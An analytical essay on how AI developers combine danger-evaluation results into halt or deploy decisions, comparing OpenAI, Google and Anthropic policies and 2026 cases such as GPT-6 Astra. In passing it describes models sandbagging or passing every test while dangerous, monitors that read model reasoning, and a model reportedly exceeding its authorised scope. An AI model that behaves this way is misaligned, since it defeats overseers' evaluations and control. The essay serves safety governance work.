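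At a cost ratio of 1,000, the best plan is to run the trial after one or two failures and halt at once after three. Out of 10,000 models, this plan runs trials on about 4,000, releases about 0.3 of the 100 dangerous ones and halts 164 safe ones. The best rule without a trial, which is to halt on two failures, releases 0.7 dangerous models and halts 806 safe ones. Adding the trial reduces the total loss from about 1,480 to about 560, in units of one halted safe model.

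The saving depends on how accurate the trial is. Hong and colleagues' trial of novices doing laboratory work had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. With that sensitivity and a specificity of 0.95, a single failure justifies the trial only at a cost ratio of about 990.

Koessler and colleagues suggest similar intermediate steps for a model that exceeds a limit on estimated risk. The developer might have to run extra in-depth evaluations, possibly with outside evaluators. Or it might have to notify its board or a regulator, who could have the power to veto the release.

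The other intermediate response is to deploy with safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends additional safeguards once a model reaches a dangerous capability threshold, because the developer can no longer argue that the model is simply unable to do the harm. Let s be the cost of the safeguards on a safe model, as a fraction of the cost of halting it, and let e be the share of the harm from a dangerous model that they prevent. If X is prior odds × likelihood ratio × cost ratio, then the developer should:

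- Deploy without the safeguards if X is below s/e
- Deploy with them if X is between s/e and (1 − s)/(1 − e)
- Halt if X is above (1 − s)/(1 − e)

With s = 0.05 and e = 0.80, one failure out of five justifies the safeguards once the cost ratio reaches about 320, and halting once it reaches about 24,000. With two failures, these thresholds fall to about 9 and 670. A developer with a cost ratio of 1,000 would therefore use the safeguards after one failure and halt after two.

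The value of e depends on the danger. Filters may stop most people who would use a model to plan an attack, but they may do little to stop a model from deceiving its overseers. If the weights are public, e may be close to zero, since anyone can remove the safeguards. When e is no larger than s, the middle option is not worth choosing, and the developer must either deploy or halt.

### The case for halting on a single failure

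The main argument for the any-failure rule is that some harms are irreversible. A developer can release a halted model a month later, but it cannot undo the harm from a released model that has helped someone make a pathogen. If that harm could kill a million people, a cost ratio in the thousands looks low, and the any-failure rule is the right choice even when the tests are independent and have good error rates.

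This argument proves too much. In the running example, one failure instead of none multiplies the odds of danger by 36. If the cost ratio is high enough to halt the model after one failure, multiplying it by 36 would be enough to halt the model after no failures. Someone who says that any chance of catastrophe is unacceptable should not be reassured by five passes, and should object more to the size of the suite than to the rule.

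Kaur calculates how many prompts a model must answer without a harmful response to satisfy the regulator, given a cost ratio of 100 and even prior odds. Distinguishing a 1% rate of harmful answers from half that rate takes 915 prompts, and distinguishing a 0.01% rate from half that rate takes about 92,000. For rare harms, the developer may therefore be unable to justify deployment with this kind of test, even if the model gives no harmful answers.

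A better argument for the any-failure rule is that nobody knows the prior or the error rates. The required cost ratio is 5,070 if each test has a sensitivity of 0.80, but only 208 if each has a sensitivity of 0.50. If the developer thinks these two cases are equally likely, the required ratio is about 400. This is much closer to 208 than to 5,070 because a dangerous model is about 24 times as likely to fail exactly one test if the sensitivity is 0.50. If the developer also thinks the prior is equally likely to be 1% or 10%, the required ratio falls to about 70.

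Doubt about specificity has much less effect. If each test's specificity were 0.80 instead of 0.90, the required ratio would rise only from 5,070 to about 6,300, because safe models would fail exactly one test fairly often in either case. Uncertainty about the tests therefore favours acting on a single failure, and more strongly the less the developer knows about sensitivity.

Opponents can reply that a prior chosen under this much uncertainty can justify almost any decision. Koessler and colleagues similarly consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable to determine decisions, though useful for informing them. The halting condition may be most useful for working out what a decision assumes about the cost ratio. At a 1% prior, a developer who wants to release a model after one failure out of five is assuming a cost ratio below 5,070 if the tests are strong, or below 208 if they are weak. People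 who can't agree on a cost ratio may still agree that 208 is too low for a biological weapon.

Rules often imply a cost ratio that nobody has stated. Böttcher and Felder discuss 2013 European guidelines that advised doctors not to test for stable coronary artery disease if its probability was below 15% or above 85%. The tests were wrong about 15% of the time, so a doctor would make fewer mistakes by not testing outside that range. Counting mistakes this way assumes that missing the disease is exactly as bad as treating a healthy patient.

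### The case for waiting for several failures

One argument for requiring more failures is that it holds back fewer safe models. Among 10,000 models with a 1% prior probability of being dangerous, the any-failure rule with five tests halts about 3,250 more safe models than the two-failure rule and catches less than one more dangerous model. A halted model might have helped with medical research or found software flaws before attackers did. If those benefits are large, the cost ratio is lower than the harm from a dangerous model alone would suggest.

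But the loss from a halt depends on how long it lasts. If the developer can investigate a failure and clear a safe model in three weeks, the loss is three weeks of use, and the cost ratio is far higher than if a halt meant abandoning the model. Quicker investigations would therefore remove part of the case against the any-failure rule.

The best rule also depends on whose losses count. A developer bears most of the cost of a delay, while the public bears most of the harm from a dangerous model. Suppose the true cost ratio is 10,000 but the developer would bear only 1% of the harm. Its own cost ratio is then 100, and at a 1% prior it would wait for three failures out of five, even though the any-failure rule is best for society. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators are ultimately the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk is acceptable. They also recommend setting limits in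 advance, because a company has strong incentives to find a risk acceptable once it has seen the estimate. However, a fixed limit rewards a company for producing a low estimate.

False alarms also lead people to stop acting on halts. Under the any-failure rule with five tests, only one halt in 40 is of a dangerous model. If staff overrule just 6% of halts, without being able to tell which models are dangerous, the rule catches no more dangerous models than halting on three failures would. It would still stop 38% of safe models, compared with 1% under the three-failure rule. The any-failure rule therefore catches more dangerous models only if staff act on almost every halt, and its frequent false alarms make that less likely than under any other rule.

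The developer could give the power to overrule to someone outside the release team. It could also make the first response mild enough that people don't mind carrying it out, as the investigation step above does. If staff overrule only single failures, they have in effect switched to the two-failure rule. That may be the better rule, but the developer should adopt it openly, because otherwise the sensitivity it publishes will be wrong.

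Competition is another argument for tolerating failures. If a rival will release an equally dangerous model next month, halting prevents only a month of harm, which lowers the cost ratio. Koessler and colleagues point out that if every company reasons this way, each behaves recklessly partly because it expects the others to, and together they cause the harm that each treats as inevitable.

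## Which rules developers' and regulators' policies follow

A policy that halts deployment on any failed evaluation follows the believe-the-positive rule. A policy that halts only when several evaluations agree on a failure follows a k-of-n rule, which becomes believe the negative when all n must agree. The number of evaluations therefore matters as much as the number of failures required. In the running example, requiring two failures out of two (believe the negative) gives a sensitivity of 0.64, while requiring two out of five gives 0.993.

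Published policies rarely state a rule in these terms, but they can be classified by what the developer does when a model fails some evaluations of a danger and passes others, and by whether a positive verdict stops the release or leads to something milder, such as more tests or extra safeguards. A single policy can follow different rules for different decisions. A developer who investigates after any failure, but halts the release only if the investigation confirms the result, follows the "believe the positive" rule when deciding whether to investigate and the "believe the negative" rule when deciding whether to halt.

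Three leading developers have policies that can be read this way: OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 in July 2026. None of them automatically halts a model after one failure, and none specifies how many failures would.

| | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
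| After one failure | An internal committee reviews the results and may order deeper tests | Experts assess how close the model is to the dangerous level | No fixed step; the result goes into a wider risk analysis |
| Who settles discordant results | The committee recommends, and the CEO or a delegate decides | Google's own experts, with outside ones as needed | The CEO and the officer in charge of the policy |
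| After a positive verdict | Safeguards before release or, at the highest level, a halt to development until OpenAI has specified safeguards | Safeguards that bring the remaining risk to an acceptable level | Safeguards, with a promise to delay only in certain competitive situations |

### A failure starts an investigation

OpenAI runs a set of automated tests, called scalable evaluations, on every new frontier model. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance that suggests the model may have reached a dangerous level. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee in the table, which can decide whether the model has reached that level or ask for "deep dives" such as expert red-teaming, laboratory studies and outside assessments. The framework describes the committee clearing a model only when its scores on the automated tests are all below their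 thresholds. Reaching one threshold therefore seems to prevent routine clearance, but the framework doesn't specify what should happen if a model reaches one threshold and stays below four others.

Clean results don't bind the committee either, since it "may" clear the model but can also order a deep dive. If a model holds back during tests and the evaluators can't overcome this, OpenAI's policy is for them to use a conservative upper bound on what the model would otherwise have scored, which would turn some passes into failures.

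OpenAI says it wants its evaluations to have high precision and high recall, but its framework gives no target for either. Recall is sensitivity. Precision is the positive predictive value, the share of failures that come from dangerous models, so it depends on the prior as well as the test. At a 1% prior, the test in the running example would need a specificity of about 0.998, rather than 0.90, for four out of five failures to come from dangerous models. Unless danger evaluations are that specific, a developer has to investigate failures before treating them as findings.

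Google defines critical capability levels, each the minimum capability a model would need to cause a particular severe harm. It sets an "alert threshold" below each one to flag models that might reach that level before the next full assessment. In the running example, lowering the usual threshold by half a standard deviation catches 91% of dangerous models instead of 80%, but also flags 22% of safe models instead of 10%. A lower threshold is a sensible screen if the follow-up assessment is good. Google can use expert opinion as well as scores in its alert thresholds.

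Updates to an existing model go through an extra screening step, which makes dangerous ones easier to miss. Google repeats the full assessment only if an update has meaningful new capabilities that the company believes could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. A dangerous update is therefore caught only if Google recognizes the change as significant, the model reaches the alert threshold, and experts judge it dangerous. If each step independently catches 90% of dangerous models, the full sequence catches 73% of dangerous updates, compared with 81% of dangerous first releases, which skip the initial step. OpenAI has a similar rule. When it fine-tunes or compresses a model that is below its lower danger level, the resulting model ordinarily needs no further safety measures unless there is reason to think its capability has risen significantly. Small upgrades are also the models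 most likely to be just past a threshold, where tests are least sensitive.

### Judgement has no fixed error rates

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all rely on judgement when results disagree. OpenAI's decision reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Google says its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold.

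A policy like this has no fixed sensitivity or specificity, because the same words allow very different rules. With the five tests of the running example, one committee could treat a single failure as decisive and another could wait for four, and both would be following the policy. A committee could also change its mind from one model to the next:

| How the committee decides | Se | Sp |
| --- | --- | --- |
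| Always halts at one failure | 0.9997 | 0.590 |
| Always halts at three | 0.942 | 0.991 |
| Always halts at four | 0.737 | 0.9995 |
| Halts at two for half the models and at four for the rest | 0.865 | 0.959 |

The inconsistent committee does worse on both measures than one that always waits for three failures, because it halts some models with two failures and releases others with three, even though three failures are stronger evidence of danger.

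The argument for judgement is that reviewers know things that a count leaves out. If they know that a grader rejects correct answers, they should discount a pass on that test. OpenAI gives the methodological soundness of a result as an example of what the committee should weigh. Anthropic's original 2023 policy relied on tests specified in advance, which the company dropped in October 2024. It said that such tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. These are good reasons to change the tests but weaker reasons to leave out the rule that combines the results, since a developer could restate that rule each time it changed the suite.

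If judgement decides, the error rates depend on who is judging. OpenAI's leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group and its chair, and can make decisions without the group, although the board can reverse them. The company's capacity to assess dangers is in dispute. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, which OpenAI denies. At Anthropic, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must also approve it if the case for going ahead depends heavily on other developers' models being risky too.

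### Ruling danger out

Between October 2024 and February 2026, Anthropic's policy required stronger safeguards for a model unless there was an affirmative case that it was far enough from each danger threshold. This resembles the "believe the positive" rule, but it differs from the any-failure rule because the number of failures it allows depends on the prior.

If a standard treats danger as ruled out when its probability is below 0.1%, the number of failures it allows depends on the prior. At a 1% prior, one failure out of five leaves a probability of 0.02% and two leave 0.7%, so the standard works like a 2-of-5 rule. At a 30% prior, one failure leaves 0.8%, so all five results must be clean, as under the any-failure rule. If a tenth of dangerous models recognise and pass every test, even five clean results at that prior leave about 7%, so this suite can't rule the danger out. Unlike a fixed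 k-of-n rule, the standard therefore becomes stricter as models become more capable, without anyone rewriting it.

Anthropic described version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risks acceptable. Version 3, from February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. The requirement for a "strong argument" that a model is safe is now mostly among the recommendations. Anthropic itself must publish a report every three to six months on the risks of its models and whether the benefits justify them. It must also separately analyze any significantly more capable model it releases publicly between reports.

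### What a positive verdict leads to

OpenAI has two danger levels. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk, for example by helping people with basic technical training make known biological threats, and needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of threat, and OpenAI's policy is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Of the three policies, this comes closest to requiring a true halt, although OpenAI sets the standard for ending it.

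The definitions of the levels often contain an "or". A model reaches the Critical level for cyberattacks if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Tests of the two routes should therefore combine by the any-failure rule, even if several tests of the same route are counted together. The same rule applies across areas, since in all three policies a good result on biology doesn't offset a bad one on hacking. The any-failure rule is the top layer of the nested rules described earlier. The policies leave the lower layer, how to combine several tests of one ability, to judgement.

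Google also defines "tracked" capability levels for some dangers, which are below the critical levels and cover significant but less than severe risks. Google considers the risk acceptable if a model reaches neither a tracked nor a critical level. If a model does reach one, Google can still proceed if safeguards reduce the remaining risk enough. For dangers from misuse, Google requires deployment safeguards only before external release, so a positive verdict doesn't stop the company from using the model internally.

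In two situations, Anthropic promises to delay a model that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research. If it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, though the promise lapses if it loses its lead. If all the competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will delay until its own are at least as good. In other cases it says it would "strongly consider" pausing. Two models with identical test results could therefore be treated differently depending on what competitors are doing.

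All three policies take competitors into account in some way because, as the previous section explains, a halt prevents less harm if someone else will release an equally dangerous model. Google considers what other public models can do when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, but it must publicly announce the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the competitor. The announcement lets outsiders see that the policy's cost ratio has changed.

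The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) takes the same layered form. It asks developers who sign it to go ahead only if they judge each serious risk, and the overall risk, to be acceptable, with a safety margin for errors in the assessment. This is the any-failure rule across dangers, with an extra check on the total that would catch a model close to the limit in several areas at once. Developers decide how many failed tests make one risk unacceptable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) shows how the company's practices fit the code and a Californian law on frontier AI. It sets out risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, although the company's main framework doesn't track manipulation.

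Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed compulsory testing by government agencies or licensed outside bodies, with regulators able to block releases, and even internal training, if the risk is unacceptable. A regulator with that power would also have to choose a combination rule. Its error rates would be easier to defend in court if it had chosen the rule before seeing the results.

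### Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's precautionary ratings

Anthropic applied the "rule out" standard when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company hadn't shown that the model gave enough help with biological weapons to need ASL-3 safeguards, but it applied them because it couldn't rule this out. The safeguards included filters on dangerous requests, controls on who could bypass those filters, and tighter security.

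This followed the "believe the positive" rule with a mild consequence, which can be justified at a much lower cost ratio than a halt. Anthropic still plans to keep protections at least this strong, however new models score on tests of help with known weapons. The results of those tests therefore now make little difference, and the uncertain question is now whether models can help experts design new weapons.

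OpenAI has also acted under uncertainty. It says it strengthened its safeguards and testing in June 2025, when its models were approaching the High level for biology. According to the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, it treated that model as High for cyberattacks in February 2026 as a precaution. A precautionary rating has little downside if the safeguards barely inconvenience ordinary users, and it provides protection while evaluators work out which of their results to believe.

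### Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was a harder case because the doubt concerned the Critical level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out that the unreleased model had reached that level for cyberattacks. It cited expert assessments and its latest internal evaluations, which showed large advances in coding and cybersecurity. It didn't name individual tests or give scores, so outsiders can't tell whether Astra failed every cyber evaluation or only some.

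OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. It isolated the testing environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and set up automated monitors to read the model's reasoning and interrupt risky actions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the monitoring uses about 20% extra computing. The framework calls for halting development of a model at the Critical level, but OpenAI had said only that it couldn't rule that level out. A rule for discordant or uncertain results should settle in advance whether a model in that position counts as Critical.

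OpenAI then ran more evaluations and concluded on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* sets out stronger safeguards for the release. The company had taken precautions 25 days before the verdict. This is the main advantage of separating the two steps, because Astra would otherwise have spent those weeks under the old controls. But the verdict didn't stop the release, so for a developer that can produce new safeguards quickly, OpenAI's Critical level works more as a requirement to add safeguards than to stop.

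### GPT-6.1 Astra and the gates between stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), cited a Wall Street Journal report that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. That is a tendency, not one of the three capabilities that OpenAI's framework tracks, so the framework's thresholds didn't trigger the clearest halt of the year. If the report is right, OpenAI followed the believe-the-positive rule by letting one kind of bad behaviour stop the whole model.

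The company has since built that rule into its process. A model now needs a safety review to move from research to internal use, and another to move from there to public release. Failing either review stops it. Three such reviews with the running example's error rates and independent errors would stop 99.2% of dangerous models but clear only 73% of safe ones. In practice the reviews probably share evaluators and evidence, so they would stop fewer dangerous models and fewer safe ones.

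### Conflicting evidence on automated research

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is the best-documented case of conflicting evidence. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. A model also crosses it if the pace of AI progress has doubled, or Anthropic expects it to double, and in either case AI doing the research is plausibly the cause. This second route requires both an actual or expected doubling and that plausible cause, so the threshold is an all-failure rule inside an any-failure rule.

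In August 2026, Anthropic judged that its models hadn't crossed the threshold. Webull, an investors' news feed, reports that the company's most concrete task tests had begun to saturate, which means they could no longer register improvements. Anthropic relied instead on its estimate that its research wasn't yet moving twice as fast as it would without AI. It rated the risk as low but said it had become less confident. A saturated test is inconclusive at best, so in effect Anthropic cleared its models on one favourable piece of evidence after the others had become uninformative.

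Part of that evidence comes from surveys of Anthropic's staff. METR reviewed the equivalent section of an earlier report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* and had no complaint about how Anthropic presented its evidence. But it recommended larger survey samples, more detailed answer options, and other measures that would give earlier warning. It also pointed out that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

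The verdict lasted about three months. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic said in early November, in documents for its stock market listing, that it might soon reach the threshold but had not identified any current model as over it. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, citing Gizmodo, reports that the version of 10 November treated the threshold as already reached. Both accounts are second-hand. Playtech attributes the change to a reassessment of what future models could do, not to a new discovery about an existing one. The policy allows this because it treats an expected doubling the same as an observed one.

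Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay, and that the company wanted to meet a higher standard first. If the prior and the cost ratio are high enough, a developer can justify a pause like this without a failed evaluation, because the halting condition is met before any test has run.

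### Moving the threshold

Critics say that developers redraw their danger thresholds when models get close to them. Google's framework openly allows this. If a model triggers an alert but its capabilities are still far from the critical level and the risk remains acceptable, Google may raise the alert threshold.

The effect on the error rates depends on why the developer changes the threshold. Suppose a developer raises it by half a standard deviation whenever a model crosses it, and releases any model that falls below the new threshold. Models that never crossed the old threshold are unaffected, so the result is the same as using the higher threshold from the start. In the running example, sensitivity falls from 0.80 to 0.63, and specificity rises from 0.90 to 0.96. If the developer instead always raises the threshold above the model's score, the test never halts any model.

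Raising a threshold is reasonable if separate evidence shows that it was too low. The closer assessment then acts as a second test, and the developer follows the all-failure rule by clearing a model that failed the first test but passed the second. That decision is only as reliable as the second test. One check on the developer's motives is whether it ever lowers a threshold on similar evidence, or asks anyone outside the release team to approve a change.

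Anthropic's policy has changed in ways that invite the criticism:

- In October 2024 it turned its threshold for models that can replicate and adapt on their own, which had automatically required stronger safeguards, into a checkpoint that requires more evaluation. Its reply is that the abilities it had first specified didn't warrant the stronger safeguards.
- In May 2025, the month it released Opus 4, it decided that its ASL-3 security standard need not protect against sophisticated insiders. It argued that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft.
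- In July 2026 it decided that the automated research threshold wouldn't be crossed if overall progress stayed level, even if AI was making it dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. Its reasoning was that other factors were then cancelling out the effect of AI, and might go on doing so.

Under the last change, a company's progress could come to depend mostly on AI without crossing the threshold. For example, if AI doubled the pace of research while other sources of progress slowed by half, the overall pace would stay the same. Anthropic says it wants to capture the start of runaway self-improvement but has found this hard to define. The policy's changelog doesn't say that any model had crossed the lines for replication or automated research when Anthropic moved them, so these are changes made as models approached the lines, not reversals of a finding that a model had crossed one.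 They could still have the same effect on sensitivity as a reversal.

Dropping the commitment to pause drew stronger objections. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, making future trust and coordination between developers harder, though it credits the company with admitting the change in advance. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes a similar criticism by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin and a long reply by Amodei, who listed decisions that had cost the company money, such as strict biology filters and a delay to its Mythos model. Anthropic defends the change by arguing that a developer who pauses alone may let the least careful companies set the pace. It partly replaced the commitment with published safety goals, which it says are not "hard commitments", according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

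Both sides have a point, but their arguments address different issues. The competitive argument concerns the cost ratio, which is lower than it looked in 2023 if Anthropic is right about its rivals. Critics object that other people had planned around the old rule. A developer that expects its cost ratio to depend on rivals could have stated this in the first version of its policy, as the current policy does in its competitor clauses.

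OpenAI's framework has had less time to accumulate changes, and its critics have focused on its wording. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* finds the 2025 version better organised than the old one but objects that it doesn't specify how confident OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, so it "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI said in the framework that it expected to update it before any model reached the Critical level. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after OpenAI said that Astra might have reached that level, Constantin reported that the company was rewriting the framework. The rewrite may well have made the rules stricter, but OpenAI was choosing them when it already had the model's results.

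OpenAI has since proposed limits that no single company could change alone. Under the proposal, as described in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), developers would share capability thresholds and would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each one. OpenAI would base the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and on other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. A test that leaves out those gains would miss the models that depend on them most. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's published scores, because they come from its internal code, so a developer could still change where it falls relative to a shared threshold by changing how it measures.
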